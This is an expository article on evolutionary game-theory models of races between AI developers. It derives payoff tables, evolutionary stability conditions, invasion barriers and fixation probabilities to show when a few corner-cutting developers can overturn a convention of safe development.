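# When a few unsafe developers can overturn a safe-development convention: invasion analysis in evolutionary models of AI races

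## The race model and what counts as an invasion

Evolutionary models of AI races are mathematical models of how AI developers, such as companies or states, compete. Each developer either follows safety precautions or skips them to move faster, and over time developers copy those who do well. When all or nearly all developers follow precautions, the population has a safe convention. No authority enforces this convention, so it lasts as long as developers find it worth copying. Invasion analysis is the study of what happens to the convention when a few developers start skipping precautions. Others may copy them until the convention collapses, or the few may fall behind and return to following precautions.

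The method comes from evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to explain animal behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces the idea to R. A. Fisher, who in 1930 tried to explain why so many species have about as many males as females, even where most males never mate. Fisher's answer was that members of the rarer sex can expect more grandchildren, so the ratio drifts towards one to one. A trait's success therefore depends on how common it is. John Maynard Smith and George Price built a theory of animal conflict on this principle in 1973, and social scientists later borrowed it, since "evolution" here can also mean a change in beliefs and norms.

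In an AI race model, the population is the set of developers who watch and learn from one another. A strategy is a fixed rule of conduct, such as "always follow precautions". The payoff is what a developer earns on average from its races, which depends on both its own strategy and its rivals'. Imitation replaces biological birth and death, so a strategy spreads when developers adopt it in place of their own, without anyone having to go bankrupt. A "mutant", a term borrowed from biology, is a developer trying something that the others are not doing. An invasion succeeds when the mutant's strategy spreads from a handful of developers to the whole population.

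### The race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) sets out the model on which much of this literature builds. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in 2020 with a more cautious abstract, which refers to an "alleged" AI race and gives the lack of data as the reason for modelling one.

Two developers compete for a dominant position in some field of AI. At normal pace the work takes W rounds. Whoever finishes first takes a prize B, and if both finish together they split it. Each round also brings in a smaller benefit b from products sold along the way, which the two share in proportion to their speed. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, treats W as the average length of a race that has a fixed chance of continuing after each round. For an average of 100 rounds, that chance is 99 per cent.

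A developer who acts safely in a round incurs a cost c and moves at a pace of 1. One who acts unsafely avoids this cost and moves at a pace s > 1, and so needs only W/s rounds to finish. Han and colleagues mostly use s = 1.5, so an unsafe developer finishes in about 67 rounds when a safe one needs 100.

This advantage comes with two risks. The first is a setback, an accident or failure that wipes out everything the unsafe developer has earned. Its probability is proportional to the share of rounds in which the developer skipped precautions, up to p_r for a developer who always skips them. The second risk is detection. In each round, outsiders discover the unsafe work with probability p_fo. If they do, nobody uses the product and the developer loses its income for that round.

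The two basic strategies are Always Safe (AS), which takes precautions in every round, and Always Unsafe (AU), which never does. Neither responds to what the rival does. Han and colleagues add a conditional strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival. The average payoffs per round for AS and AU are as follows.

| Own strategy | Rival plays AS | Rival plays AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c |
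| AU | (1 − p_r) × [sB/W + (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1)] | (1 − p_r) × [sB/(2W) + (1 − p_fo²) × b/2] |

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) explains that the terms in B come from dividing the prize by the number of rounds taken to win it. Two safe developers finish together after W rounds and each receive half the prize, or B/(2W) per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize after only W/s rounds, or sB/W per round. The safe developer then receives only its share of b, minus the cost of its precautions.

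With c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5, B = 10,000, W = 100, a setback risk of 0.6 and a detection probability of 0.5, two safe developers earn 51 each per round. If one of them is unsafe instead, it earns about 60.5 and its safe rival earns 1.8. Two unsafe developers earn 30.6 each. The parameter values are illustrative, not measured. Han concedes that data on the risks and gains of cutting corners are usually missing early in a technology's life. The model's structure has nonetheless remained in use. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers play a version of it, again with an unsafe pace of 1.5 and a setback risk that grew with the share of unsafe choices.

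### Early and late races

The most important comparison in the payoffs is between B/W, the prize spread over the rounds it takes to win, and b, the market income per round. B/W is far larger than b in an early race, where the prize is within reach, and far smaller in a late race, where the goal is distant. With B = 10,000 and b = 4, the two are equal at W = 2,500. B/W is 100 if the race takes 100 rounds and 0.01 if it takes a million.

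For a setback risk of 0.6, Han and colleagues calculated that unsafe developers dominate the population in the early race but lose out to safe ones in the late race. With a million rounds and a detection probability of 0.1, two safe developers earn about 1.0 each per round, while an unsafe developer paired with a safe one earns 0.87. Against an unsafe rival, a safe developer also earns slightly more than an unsafe one (0.84 against 0.80). Skipping precautions in such a long race gains a developer only a larger share of b and the saving of c, which is too little to justify a 60 per cent chance of losing everything. A distant goal is not enough to make safety the better choice if the setback risk is low. At a risk of 0.2, the same unsafe developer earns 1.74 against a safe rival, more than the 1.0 or so it would earn by taking precautions.

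Detection matters in the late race but hardly at all in the early one, because Han and colleagues define it so that a developer caught being unsafe loses the round's income but never the prize. In the early-race example, raising the chance of detection in every round from zero to certainty lowers what an unsafe developer earns against a safe rival from 61 to 60. Detection would have a very different effect if a regulator could disqualify an unsafe winner.

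### The early race as a two-by-two table

Since b, c and p_fo barely move the early-race payoffs, one can drop them and measure everything in units of B/W. A single number then carries all the information about unsafe development, the risk-adjusted speed

q = (1 − p_r) × s.

The quantity (1 − p_r)s is an unsafe developer's speed, s, multiplied by the probability that no setback wipes out its winnings. At s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6, it is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. The payoff matrix reduces to four entries.

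| Own strategy | Rival plays AS | Rival plays AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS | 1/2 | 0 |
| AU | q | q/2 |

For q = 0.6, the entries are 0.5, 0, 0.6 and 0.3. The full formulas, divided by 100, give 0.51, 0.018, 0.605 and 0.306, so the simplification changes each entry by less than 0.02.

The zero is questionable because it assumes that an unsafe developer always beats a safe one. A developer only 1 per cent faster than its rival takes the whole prize, and if an unsafe developer suffers a setback, the prize is lost rather than passing to its safe rival. One could just as well suppose that the safe developer then goes on to finish and collects the prize. Its payoff against an unsafe rival would be p_r instead of 0. At a setback risk of 0.6, that is twice what an unsafe developer earns against another unsafe one, so cutting corners in an unsafe population would no longer be the better choice. Results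 that depend on the zero therefore apply to races in which the runner-up does not benefit from an accident at the leading developer, perhaps because the leader has already captured the market or because the accident discredits the whole field.

Han and colleagues examined a change in the opposite direction, in which a setback also destroys part or all of the safe rival's payoff. This makes almost no difference in the early race because the safe rival has next to nothing to lose.

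### When everyone would be better off safe

The table gives a quick answer to whether developers as a group do better by all being safe or all being unsafe. In a wholly safe population each earns 1/2, and in a wholly unsafe one each earns q/2. Safety pays more when

1/2 > q/2, that is, when (1 − p_r) × s < 1, that is, when p_r > 1 − 1/s.

The threshold is 0.33 at s = 1.5, 0.5 if skipping precautions doubles the pace, and 0.67 if it triples the pace. Han and colleagues show that the threshold does not depend on how many developers compete in a single race. In the late race, speed no longer affects the comparison, and the threshold becomes 1 − (b − 2c)/(b × (1 − p_fo²)), which is 0.5 for b = 4 and c = 1 if nobody ever detects unsafe work.

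In the early race, universal corner-cutting can be better for developers than universal safety because the model divides payoffs by the number of rounds. Two unsafe rivals split the same prize as two safe ones and also risk a setback, but they reach the prize sooner and so earn more per round, as if they could go straight on to another race of the same kind. If developers cared only about the total they won, each of two unsafe rivals could expect (1 − p_r)/2 of the prize, and universal safety would be better at any setback risk above zero. The threshold of 0.33 therefore depends on a judgement that reaching the prize sooner is valuable in itself, which is reasonable to believe of a useful technology but which the race model does not establish.

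"Better" here also means better for developers, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the population's average payoff. In the basic model, a setback ruins only the developer who suffers it, and none of the four entries includes harm to users or bystanders. If unsafe AI also injures people outside the race, counting those injuries would lower the setback risk at which universal safety becomes preferable, so 1 − 1/s is an upper limit on that threshold.

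Above the threshold, developers have a common interest in a safe convention. They may not reach one, because each developer copies the behavior with the higher individual payoff. Han and colleagues use the term "dilemma zone" for the region where imitation leads to the worse outcome.

### Who copies whom

To say where a population will go, the model needs a rule for imitation. Han and colleagues take theirs from Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. At each step, chance picks out two developers, a learner and a role model. The learner compares their average payoffs and switches to the role model's strategy with probability

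1 / (1 + e^(−β × (role model's payoff − learner's payoff))).

This expression is the Fermi function from physics. If the two developers earn the same, the learner switches half the time. The probability of switching rises toward 1 as the role model's payoff increases relative to the learner's, and falls toward 0 as it decreases. The selection intensity, β, sets how strongly payoff differences affect this choice. At β = 0, the learner ignores payoffs and switches half the time. As β grows very large, the learner always copies a more successful developer and never a less successful one.

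In the early-race example, suppose one developer out of 100 is unsafe. It earns about 60.5 per round, while the safe ones average 50.5, slightly under 51 because each of them occasionally meets the unsafe one. With β = 0.1, the value that Han and colleagues use most, a safe learner that compares itself with the unsafe developer copies it with a probability of 73 per cent. If the unsafe developer is the learner, it still has a 27 per cent chance of becoming safe. Because β multiplies a payoff difference, its effect depends on the scale of the payoffs. If payoffs are measured in units of B/W, β must be 10 to produce the same behaviour.

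Traulsen and colleagues justify these errors by noting that most differences in success are small and that the less successful sometimes replace the more successful. Such accidents average out in a large population, but they can decide the outcome in a small one like the field of leading AI developers.

Other imitation rules would also work. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) also describes one in which the probability of copying rises linearly with the payoff difference, and the Fermi rule reduces to this rule when β is small. Many models also include occasional random changes of strategy. In *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, for example, a player revising its strategy sometimes draws a new one at random instead of imitating a peer. This is how a first unsafe developer can appear when there is nobody unsafe to imitate. Han and colleagues assume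 that these random changes are so rare that one invasion ends before the next begins.

It is an open question whether people, let alone companies, learn in this way. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* mentions behavioural experiments that led some theorists to conclude that people imitate others quite differently from how the models assume, and that this changes the results for cooperation.

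### Three questions about an invasion

"Can unsafe developers overturn a safe convention?" runs together several questions that need different tests.

Evolutionary stability concerns whether the first unsafe developer gains. Nearly all of its rivals are safe, so only the AS column of the two-by-two table matters. In that column, the unsafe developer earns q and the others earn 1/2. At q = 0.6 it does better than they do, so others are likely to copy it.

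Unsafe developers who would earn less than safe ones if they acted alone can earn more if enough of them act at once. Suppose the setback risk is a little higher, so that q = 0.4. One unsafe developer in a safe population now earns 0.4 while the others earn 0.5, so it would do better to switch back. But if half the population turns unsafe at once, say because a new group of developers enters the field, a safe developer meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often and averages 0.25, while an unsafe one averages 0.3. Safe development now earns less, even though the technology and its risks haven't changed, because a safe developer earns nothing against an unsafe rival. The tipping point lies somewhere between one unsafe developer and half the population, and its distance from an all-safe population measures how large a shock the convention can absorb.

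*How likely is a takeover by chance?* The comparisons above use average earnings, which do not fully determine who copies whom under the Fermi rule. With finitely many developers, a strategy that earns less can spread through a run of lucky imitations, perhaps far enough to pass the tipping point, after which its higher payoff favours further spread. A profitable unsafe strategy can also disappear because its only user happens to copy a safe developer. Traulsen and colleagues note that a lone cooperator among defectors has a small chance of surviving in a finite population, even in a game where defection always pays better. The same is true of a lone unsafe developer who earns less than its safe rivals.

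## Evolutionary stability and the invasion barrier

Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, devised the standard test of whether a habit shared by a whole population is safe from a newcomer who might gain by deviating from it. They wanted to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to kill. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks hold back when an opponent turns and exposes its side. Biologists usually explained such restraint as good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price needed the test to find out whether restraint could last if each animal did only what was good for itself.

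They called such a habit an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Roughly, it is a strategy that no mutant can outperform as long as most of the population uses it. They simulated contests between five fighting styles and tested each by reading down one column of the payoff table. In a population almost entirely of Hawks, which attack without restraint, nearly every opponent is a Hawk. Against a Hawk, another Hawk earned −19.5 on average, while a Mouse, which flees as soon as its opponent turns dangerous, earned 19.5. Mice would therefore spread, so Hawk is not an ESS. The 80 points that a Hawk earns against a Mouse don't help it, because Mice are so rare.

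For the exact definition, write E(X, Y) for the average payoff of a player who uses X against an opponent who uses Y. Strategy I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I), or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

Under the first condition, a rare mutant earns less than the incumbents because nearly everyone it meets is an incumbent. The second condition applies when a mutant does exactly as well as the incumbents. Such a mutant can multiply by chance until mutants often meet each other, and then the outcome depends on who does better against a mutant.

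When two strategies tie, a harmless one can spread and make the population vulnerable to a harmful one. One of the simulated styles, Retaliator, fights by the rules unless its opponent attacks. Retaliators and Mice never attack each other, so they earn 29.0 in every pairing. Maynard Smith and Price counted Retaliator as an ESS because no style did better against it, but it fails the exact definition they gave later in the same article, which requires a strictly higher payoff where Retaliator and Mouse tie. Mice can therefore spread through a Retaliator population by drift. Once they exceed 7 per cent, Retaliator is replaced as the most common style by a third style, which attacks occasionally and keeps attacking opponents who don't hit back. The race model has a similar tie, since Always Safe and the conditional strategy behave identically when nobody is unsafe. The calculations below leave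 out the conditional strategy and compare Always Safe (AS) only with Always Unsafe (AU).

Nash equilibrium, the better-known concept, is slightly weaker than an ESS. If everyone uses I, the population is in Nash equilibrium when no player can gain by switching alone, that is, when E(I, I) is at least as large as E(J, I) for every J. In a strict Nash equilibrium, anyone who switches alone loses, so I meets the first ESS condition against every other J. Every strict Nash equilibrium is therefore an ESS, and every ESS is a Nash equilibrium. They differ only in how they treat a tie between E(I, I) and E(J, I), which a Nash equilibrium allows, a strict one rules out, and an ESS allows only if its second condition holds.

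### Two stable conventions in the early race

In the early race, a safe developer earns 1/2 against a safe rival and an unsafe one earns q, the risk-adjusted speed (1 − p_r) × s. AS is an ESS when

q < 1/2, that is, when p_r > 1 − 1/(2s).

The setback risk must exceed 0.67 if skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), 0.75 if s = 2, and 0.83 if s = 3. When q is exactly 1/2, the two strategies earn the same payoff against a safe rival, so stability depends on the second condition. That condition fails because AS earns nothing against AU, while AU earns 1/4 against itself. Universal safety is then a Nash equilibrium but not an ESS.

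A safe developer earns 0 against an unsafe rival, while an unsafe developer earns q/2. AU is therefore an ESS whenever the setback risk p_r is below 1, because a developer who switches to safe development alone loses the prize to its rival. The full payoff formulas change this threshold very little. With the early-race figures used earlier, including a detection probability of 0.5, a lone safe developer earns 1.8 per round from product sales, and AU stops being stable at a setback risk of about 0.98.

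At s = 1.5, developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when p_r is above 0.33, but the safe convention is stable only when p_r is above 0.67. Between these values, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although all would be better off if nobody did. At p_r = 0.5, developers in a safe population earn 0.5 each. The first to skip precautions earns 0.75, but once everyone skips them, each earns 0.375. A single defector is enough to start this process.

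Above 0.67, AS and AU are both stable. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, pointed out that a game can have more than one ESS, and that a population's initial composition then decides which one it reaches. Finding that safe development is evolutionarily stable therefore does not show that developers will arrive at it, or that they will return to it after a large disturbance. (Han and colleagues end their dilemma zone at 0.78 instead of 0.67 because they use risk-dominance, a different test that a later section explains.)

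### How a mixed population moves

To say where a mixture of safe and unsafe developers goes, one needs a rule of motion. The standard one comes from Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, and is now known as the replicator dynamics. Each strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. If x is the share of unsafe developers, the rule becomes

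rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (unsafe payoff − safe payoff).

The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when either strategy is rare, and the payoff difference determines its direction. Taylor and Jonker meant the rule to cover imitation as well as inheritance.

The Fermi rule of the race model produces similar dynamics. In a very large population, the share x of unsafe developers changes on average by x(1 − x) × tanh(β × payoff difference / 2). The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) has the same sign as its argument, so the selection intensity β affects how fast the share changes but not in which direction. Any tipping point is therefore in the same place under both rules.

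Taylor and Jonker note that with only two strategies, a strategy is an ESS exactly when it is stable under these dynamics, meaning that the population returns to it after a small enough disturbance. The invasion barrier measures how small the disturbance must be.

### Deriving the barrier

*Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (Ghatak, Rao and Shaiju, 2012) includes the barrier in its definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Against every mutant strategy, incumbents must earn more than mutants as long as the mutants' share of the population is below some positive threshold. *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (2022) reserves the term "invasion barrier" for the upper limit of such thresholds, which is the sense used here. A population with a lower barrier is more vulnerable to invasion (*Evolutionary Stable Strategies in Games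 with Fuzzy Payoffs*, 2015).

For the early race, the calculation takes a few lines. Let x again be the share of unsafe developers in a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A safe developer meets a safe rival with probability 1 − x and earns 1/2, and otherwise earns nothing. Its average is

(1 − x)/2.

An unsafe developer earns q against a safe rival and q/2 against an unsafe one, for an average of

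(1 − x)q + xq/2 = q(2 − x)/2.

The two are equal when 1 − x = q(2 − x). Collecting the terms in x gives x(1 − q) = 1 − 2q, and so

invasion barrier = (1 − 2q)/(1 − q).

Below this share the unsafe developers earn less and die out, while above it they take over. The formula gives zero at q = 1/2, where the safe convention stops being stable, and rises towards 1 as q falls to zero. In the earlier example with q = 0.4, the tipping point between one unsafe developer and half the population turns out to be one third. For s = 1.5, the barrier takes these values:

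| Setback risk p_r | Risk-adjusted speed q | Invasion barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.82 |

The barrier rises most steeply just above p_r = 0.67, where each additional percentage point of setback risk adds almost six points to it. Nobody knows the setback risk of a new technology to within a percentage point. With p_r fixed at 0.75, increasing the speed s from 1.5 to 1.8 lowers the barrier from 40 to 18 per cent, and at s = 2 the barrier disappears. A new shortcut that saves more time can therefore undo a safe convention even if nobody's attitude to risk changes.

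The barrier also depends on the zero in the payoff table. If that entry is p_r instead, because the safe developer collects the prize after its rival's setback, AS is still stable only when p_r is above 0.67, but safe development then earns more at every value of x. A safe convention could therefore recover even if nearly all developers had abandoned it. When p_r is between 0.43 and 0.67, neither convention is stable, and the population settles at a mixture, with a quarter of developers unsafe at p_r = 0.6.

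In the late race, the tipping point can disappear. With the payoffs given earlier for a million rounds, a setback risk of 0.6 and a detection probability of 0.1, a safe developer earns more than an unsafe one against either kind of rival, so no share of unsafe developers is large enough to take over.

More competitors per race make the early-race convention much easier to overturn. In Han and colleagues' version for N teams, safe teams share the prize only if all N are safe. Otherwise the unsafe teams share what remains after setbacks. In units of B/W, each team earns 1/N in a safe race, while a lone unsafe team earns q. AS is therefore an ESS only if q < 1/N, which for five teams at s = 1.5 requires a setback risk p_r above 0.87. At p_r = 0.90, the barrier is about 13 per cent for races between five developers, compared with 82 per cent for races between two. When 13 per cent of developers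 are unsafe, a safe team's four rivals are all safe only 57 per cent of the time, and the team loses the prize if even one of them is unsafe.

### Unsafe developers who arrive together

An ESS is defined against one mutant strategy at a time, and Ghatak and colleagues show that this can be misleading. In their example, each player loses a point if both make the same choice and nothing otherwise. The ESS is to choose each option with equal probability. If two kinds of mutant arrive in equal numbers, one picking the first option a quarter of the time and the other three quarters of the time, their biases cancel. Everyone then earns −1/2, and the incumbents lose the advantage they would have had over either mutant alone.

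A safe convention in the early race does not have this weakness. Ghatak and colleagues prove that a strategy can withstand several kinds of mutant at once only if it does not randomise, and that a strict Nash equilibrium can always do so if the mutants' shares are small enough. AS meets both requirements when q is below 1/2. However, the shares of mutant groups present at the same time add up. At p_r = 0.75, a group of unsafe developers with 25 per cent of the population is well short of the 40 per cent barrier. If a second group of the same size appears before the first has died out, half the population is unsafe, and unsafe developers earn 0.28 against 0.25 for safe ones. The convention then fails, although it would have survived the two groups one after the other.

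Suppose instead that the newcomers are unsafe in only some of their races, chosen at random. The barrier then applies to the proportion of all race entries that are unsafe. Newcomers who cut corners in half of their races would have to make up 80 per cent of developers to reach a barrier of 40 per cent. Consistently unsafe developers are therefore the hardest invaders to resist, and the formula already accounts for them. Pooling their winnings would not help the newcomers either. Taylor and Jonker point out that an ESS is stable even against a group whose members transfer payoffs among themselves. In the race, any such group earns less on average than the safe developers as long as the overall share of unsafe entries is below the barrier.

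### When there are only six developers

The definition assumes an infinite population and a tiny invading share, but few companies are at the frontier of AI. In a population of six, one unsafe developer makes up 17 per cent. Han (2023) notes more generally that replicator equations assume large populations and that finite populations require stochastic methods.

Part of the objection can be met by counting developers instead of shares. In a small population, it matters that nobody competes against itself. If k of Z developers are unsafe, a safe developer has k unsafe rivals, but an unsafe one has only k − 1. Safe developers thus meet unsafe ones a little more often than unsafe developers do, which lowers their earnings. Repeating the derivation with the finite-population payoffs that Han and colleagues use puts the tipping point at

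k = Z × (1 − 2q)/(1 − q) − 1,

exactly one developer fewer than the large-population formula would suggest. For a hundred developers the correction is trivial, but for six it is not. At p_r = 0.75, a barrier of 40 per cent corresponds to 2.4 developers out of six, and the correction brings this down to 1.4. One unsafe developer earns 0.375 while its safe rivals earn 0.40. Two earn 0.34 each while the others earn 0.30, although two out of six is only 33 per cent.

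At a setback risk (p_r) of 0.70, safe development is evolutionarily stable in a large population, but in a population of six the first unsafe developer gains, earning 0.45 against 0.40. A lone defector does worse than its rivals only if p_r exceeds 0.73. The convention survives two unsafe developers at 0.80 and three at 0.90. For a field this small, the number of defections the convention can survive is more informative than a percentage.

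The correction for population size does not account for chance. Among six developers, two mistaken imitations can be enough to pass the tipping point. The next section uses fixation probability to examine how often this happens. The barrier also shifts if developers copy common strategies instead of those with higher payoffs.

The payoff table assumes identical developers, but real developers differ. Fu and Ramazi (2020), in *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, studied finite populations whose members can each have a different payoff table and copy whoever currently earns most. If all members face coordination games, in which matching the majority is the better choice once it is large enough, the population always settles down. The early race is such a game when q is below 1/2. Fu and Ramazi also found that nearly all resting points are unstable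 in such mixed populations, apart from the two where everyone does the same. Their imitation rule is extreme because a single top earner sets the direction for everyone. Still, the result suggests that differences in payoffs alone are unlikely to produce lasting mixtures of safe and unsafe developers.

### Developers who never revise

In the analysis so far, every unsafe developer has been open to changing its mind. Some might not be, such as a state programme under orders to win or a company whose founder dismisses the danger. Researchers who study the spread of opinions use the terms "zealots" and "committed minority" for those who won't change their minds.

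If developers only ever copied someone who earned more, a committed unsafe minority would do limited damage. At p_r = 0.75, where the barrier is 40 per cent, a committed 10 per cent would leave everyone else safe until another 30 per cent defected. The result is very different under the Fermi rule because safe developers sometimes copy an unsafe one by mistake. Below the barrier this is normally harmless, since unsafe developers switch back more often than safe ones defect. But committed developers can be copied and never switch back, so there are fewer switches back to offset the defections.

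To find the point at which the convention gives way, let z be the committed share, x the total unsafe share including the committed, and d the amount by which safe developers out-earn unsafe ones at that x. The flows in the two directions balance when

z = x × (1 − e^(−βd)).

With payoffs in units of B/W, the value of β that Han and colleagues use most corresponds to β = 10. At this value and p_r = 0.75, a committed 5 per cent raises the total unsafe share to about 8 per cent, where it stays. The right-hand side of the equation never exceeds 0.095 at any x below the barrier, so if the committed share is larger than that, everyone else eventually becomes unsafe too. A committed minority of a little under 10 per cent can thus overturn a convention with a barrier of 40 per cent. At p_r = 0.90, the barrier is 82 per cent, but a committed 38 per cent is enough. The gap between the critical minority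 and the barrier narrows if developers make fewer mistakes. With β ten times as high, the critical minority at p_r = 0.75 is 29 per cent.

Developers committed to safety can also overturn an unsafe convention. At p_r = 0.75 and β = 10, this happens once about 19 per cent of developers are committed, for example because their governments require it. That is twice the committed minority needed to overturn the safe convention, but far less than the 60 per cent that would have to switch to safety at once if they all remained free to switch back.

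In a population of six, a single committed unsafe developer is a share well above the critical 9.5 per cent. If the others change strategy only by imitation, they will all eventually become unsafe at any setback risk below 1, because the population can never be wholly safe and, once wholly unsafe, has nobody safe left to copy. A higher setback risk makes this take much longer. A step here is one random draw of a learner and a role model, as in the model of Han and colleagues, and β is again 10. Starting from one committed unsafe developer and five safe ones, the conversion takes about 54 steps on average at p_r = 0.75, or nine chances to reconsider per developer. At p_r = 0.90, it takes about 1,200 steps, or 200 chances each.

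## Fixation probability: takeover by chance in a finite population

The invasion barrier shows which strategy earns more at a given share of unsafe developers, but not how often mistaken imitations lead a finite population to adopt the other strategy.

If developers change strategy only by copying each other, a mixed population eventually becomes all safe or all unsafe, and it stays that way because there is no other strategy left to copy. Biologists call this fixation. The fixation probability, written ρ below, is the chance that a strategy that starts with a single developer spreads to everyone.

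### From one copy to a takeover

Suppose that k of Z developers are unsafe. At each step, chance picks a learner and a role model, so k rises by one, falls by one or stays the same. It rises if a safe learner copies an unsafe role model and falls if an unsafe learner copies a safe one. Write up(k) and down(k) for the probabilities of these two events, and g(k) for their ratio:

g(k) = down(k) / up(k).

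Chance is as likely to pick a safe learner and an unsafe role model as the reverse, so that part of the calculation cancels. With the Fermi rule, only the payoffs remain:

g(k) = e^(−β × (unsafe payoff − safe payoff)).

Both payoffs are averages over all possible rivals when k developers are unsafe. If unsafe developers earn less than safe ones, g(k) is above 1 and the number of unsafe developers is more likely to fall than to rise.

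Now let F(k) be the probability that a population with k unsafe developers ends up wholly unsafe. Two values are known at once: F(0) = 0 and F(Z) = 1. For any k in between, F(k) is the average of the values one step later, weighted by their probabilities:

F(k) = up(k) × F(k + 1) + down(k) × F(k − 1) + (1 − up(k) − down(k)) × F(k).

Collecting terms gives

F(k + 1) − F(k) = g(k) × [F(k) − F(k − 1)].

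The first unsafe developer raises the probability of a takeover from 0 to F(1), which is ρ. By the last equation, a second one raises it by a further g(1) × ρ, a third by g(1) × g(2) × ρ, and so on. All Z increments together must add up to 1, so

ρ = 1 / [1 + g(1) + g(1)g(2) + … + g(1)g(2)⋯g(Z − 1)].

This is the derivation in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, and Han and colleagues use the resulting formula for their race model.

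If β = 0, payoffs have no influence, so every g(k) equals 1 and ρ = 1/Z. One developer's strategy eventually spreads to the whole population, and when payoffs don't matter, each of the Z developers has the same chance of being the one whose strategy spreads. This neutral value is the usual benchmark. Theorists say that selection favours a takeover if ρ is above 1/Z and opposes it if ρ is below. A favoured takeover can still be unlikely. Among 100 developers, the neutral value is 1 per cent, so a strategy with a 2 per cent chance of taking over counts as favoured.

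### Six developers, one of them unsafe

This example uses the early race with a setback risk of p_r = 0.75 and an unsafe pace of s = 1.5, so q = 0.375. It leaves out the small payoffs earned in each round. With B/W = 100 and β = 0.1, the effective β is again 10 when payoffs are measured in units of B/W. In a large population, the invasion barrier at this setback risk is 40 per cent.

When two of the six developers are unsafe, each unsafe developer has one unsafe rival and four safe ones, so it earns (1 × 0.1875 + 4 × 0.375)/5 = 0.3375. Each safe developer has two unsafe rivals and three safe ones, so it earns (2 × 0 + 3 × 0.5)/5 = 0.3. The other rows of the table are calculated in the same way, and each entry in the last column is the product of the values of g(k) down to that row.

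| Unsafe developers (k) | Unsafe payoff | Safe payoff | g(k) | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3750 | 0.4 | e^0.25 = 1.284 | 1.284 |
| 2 | 0.3375 | 0.3 | e^−0.375 = 0.687 | 0.882 |
| 3 | 0.3000 | 0.2 | e^−1 = 0.368 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.2625 | 0.1 | e^−1.625 = 0.197 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.2250 | 0 | e^−2.25 = 0.105 | 0.007 |

The running products add up to 2.562, so

ρ = 1/(1 + 2.562) = 0.28.

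In a group of six developers, a strategy that one developer adopts has a 1/6 chance, about 0.17, of spreading to all six if it has no effect on payoffs. The first developer to skip precautions earns less than its rivals, but selection still favours its takeover, meaning that the probability of takeover is above 0.17.

An unsafe developer is at a disadvantage only while it is the only one. At that point, the next change in the population is a return to full safety with probability 0.56 or a second defection with probability 0.44. Once two developers are unsafe, skipping precautions pays better than taking them, and the chance of a complete takeover is 0.64. Multiplying 0.44 by 0.64 again gives 0.28. If payoffs had no influence, the probability of a second defection would be 1/2 and the probability of takeover from two unsafe developers would be 1/3, so payoffs slightly lower the first and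 nearly double the second.

Restoring the round payoffs (b = 4, c = 1 and a detection probability of 0.5) lowers ρ from 0.28 to 0.25, still well above 0.17. The result depends far more on the assumption that a safe developer gets nothing when its unsafe rival suffers a setback. If the safe developer collects the prize in that case, safe developers have a higher payoff than unsafe ones at every value of k, and the chance of a takeover drops to about one in 40 million.

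### The same race in larger populations

With 100 developers and nothing else changed, the first defector earns 0.375 while the others average 0.495. The next change is more than three times as likely to be a return to safety as a second defection. The unsafe strategy stays at a disadvantage until 39 developers have adopted it. The running products grow at every step before that point, reaching about 14 billion, and their sum is about 200 billion. The probability of a takeover is therefore about 5 in a trillion.

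| Developers (Z) | Neutral value 1/Z | Takeover probability at p_r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 2 in a million |
| 100 | 0.01 | 5 in a trillion |

Selection favours the lone unsafe developer in populations of up to eight and opposes it in populations of nine or more, although at nine the two values are almost equal. The figure for 100 is more sensitive to the model's details than the figure for six. Including the round payoffs makes the figure for 100 about 30 times smaller, because small changes in payoff accumulate over 38 unfavourable steps.

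If k developers defect at once, their chance of taking over, F(k), is the sum of the first k increments in the formula. Among 100 developers, 30 simultaneous defectors take over about one time in 18, and 39 succeed about half the time. There is thus no sharp threshold, although the chance of takeover rises steeply with the number of defectors in a population of this size. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (Altrock and Traulsen, 2009) gives a similar example for ten players, with a tipping point between five and six adopters. As selection becomes stronger, the chance of takeover approaches zero for five or fewer initial adopters and one for six or more.

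### Stability against invasion and replacement

The classical definition of an ESS would pass the safe convention at p_r = 0.75, since a rare defector earns less. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, proposed a stricter definition for finite populations, which they call ESS_N. A convention meets it if two conditions hold for each alternative strategy:

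1. Selection opposes invasion, meaning that a single newcomer earns less than the others.
2. Selection opposes replacement, meaning that the newcomer's fixation probability is below 1/Z.

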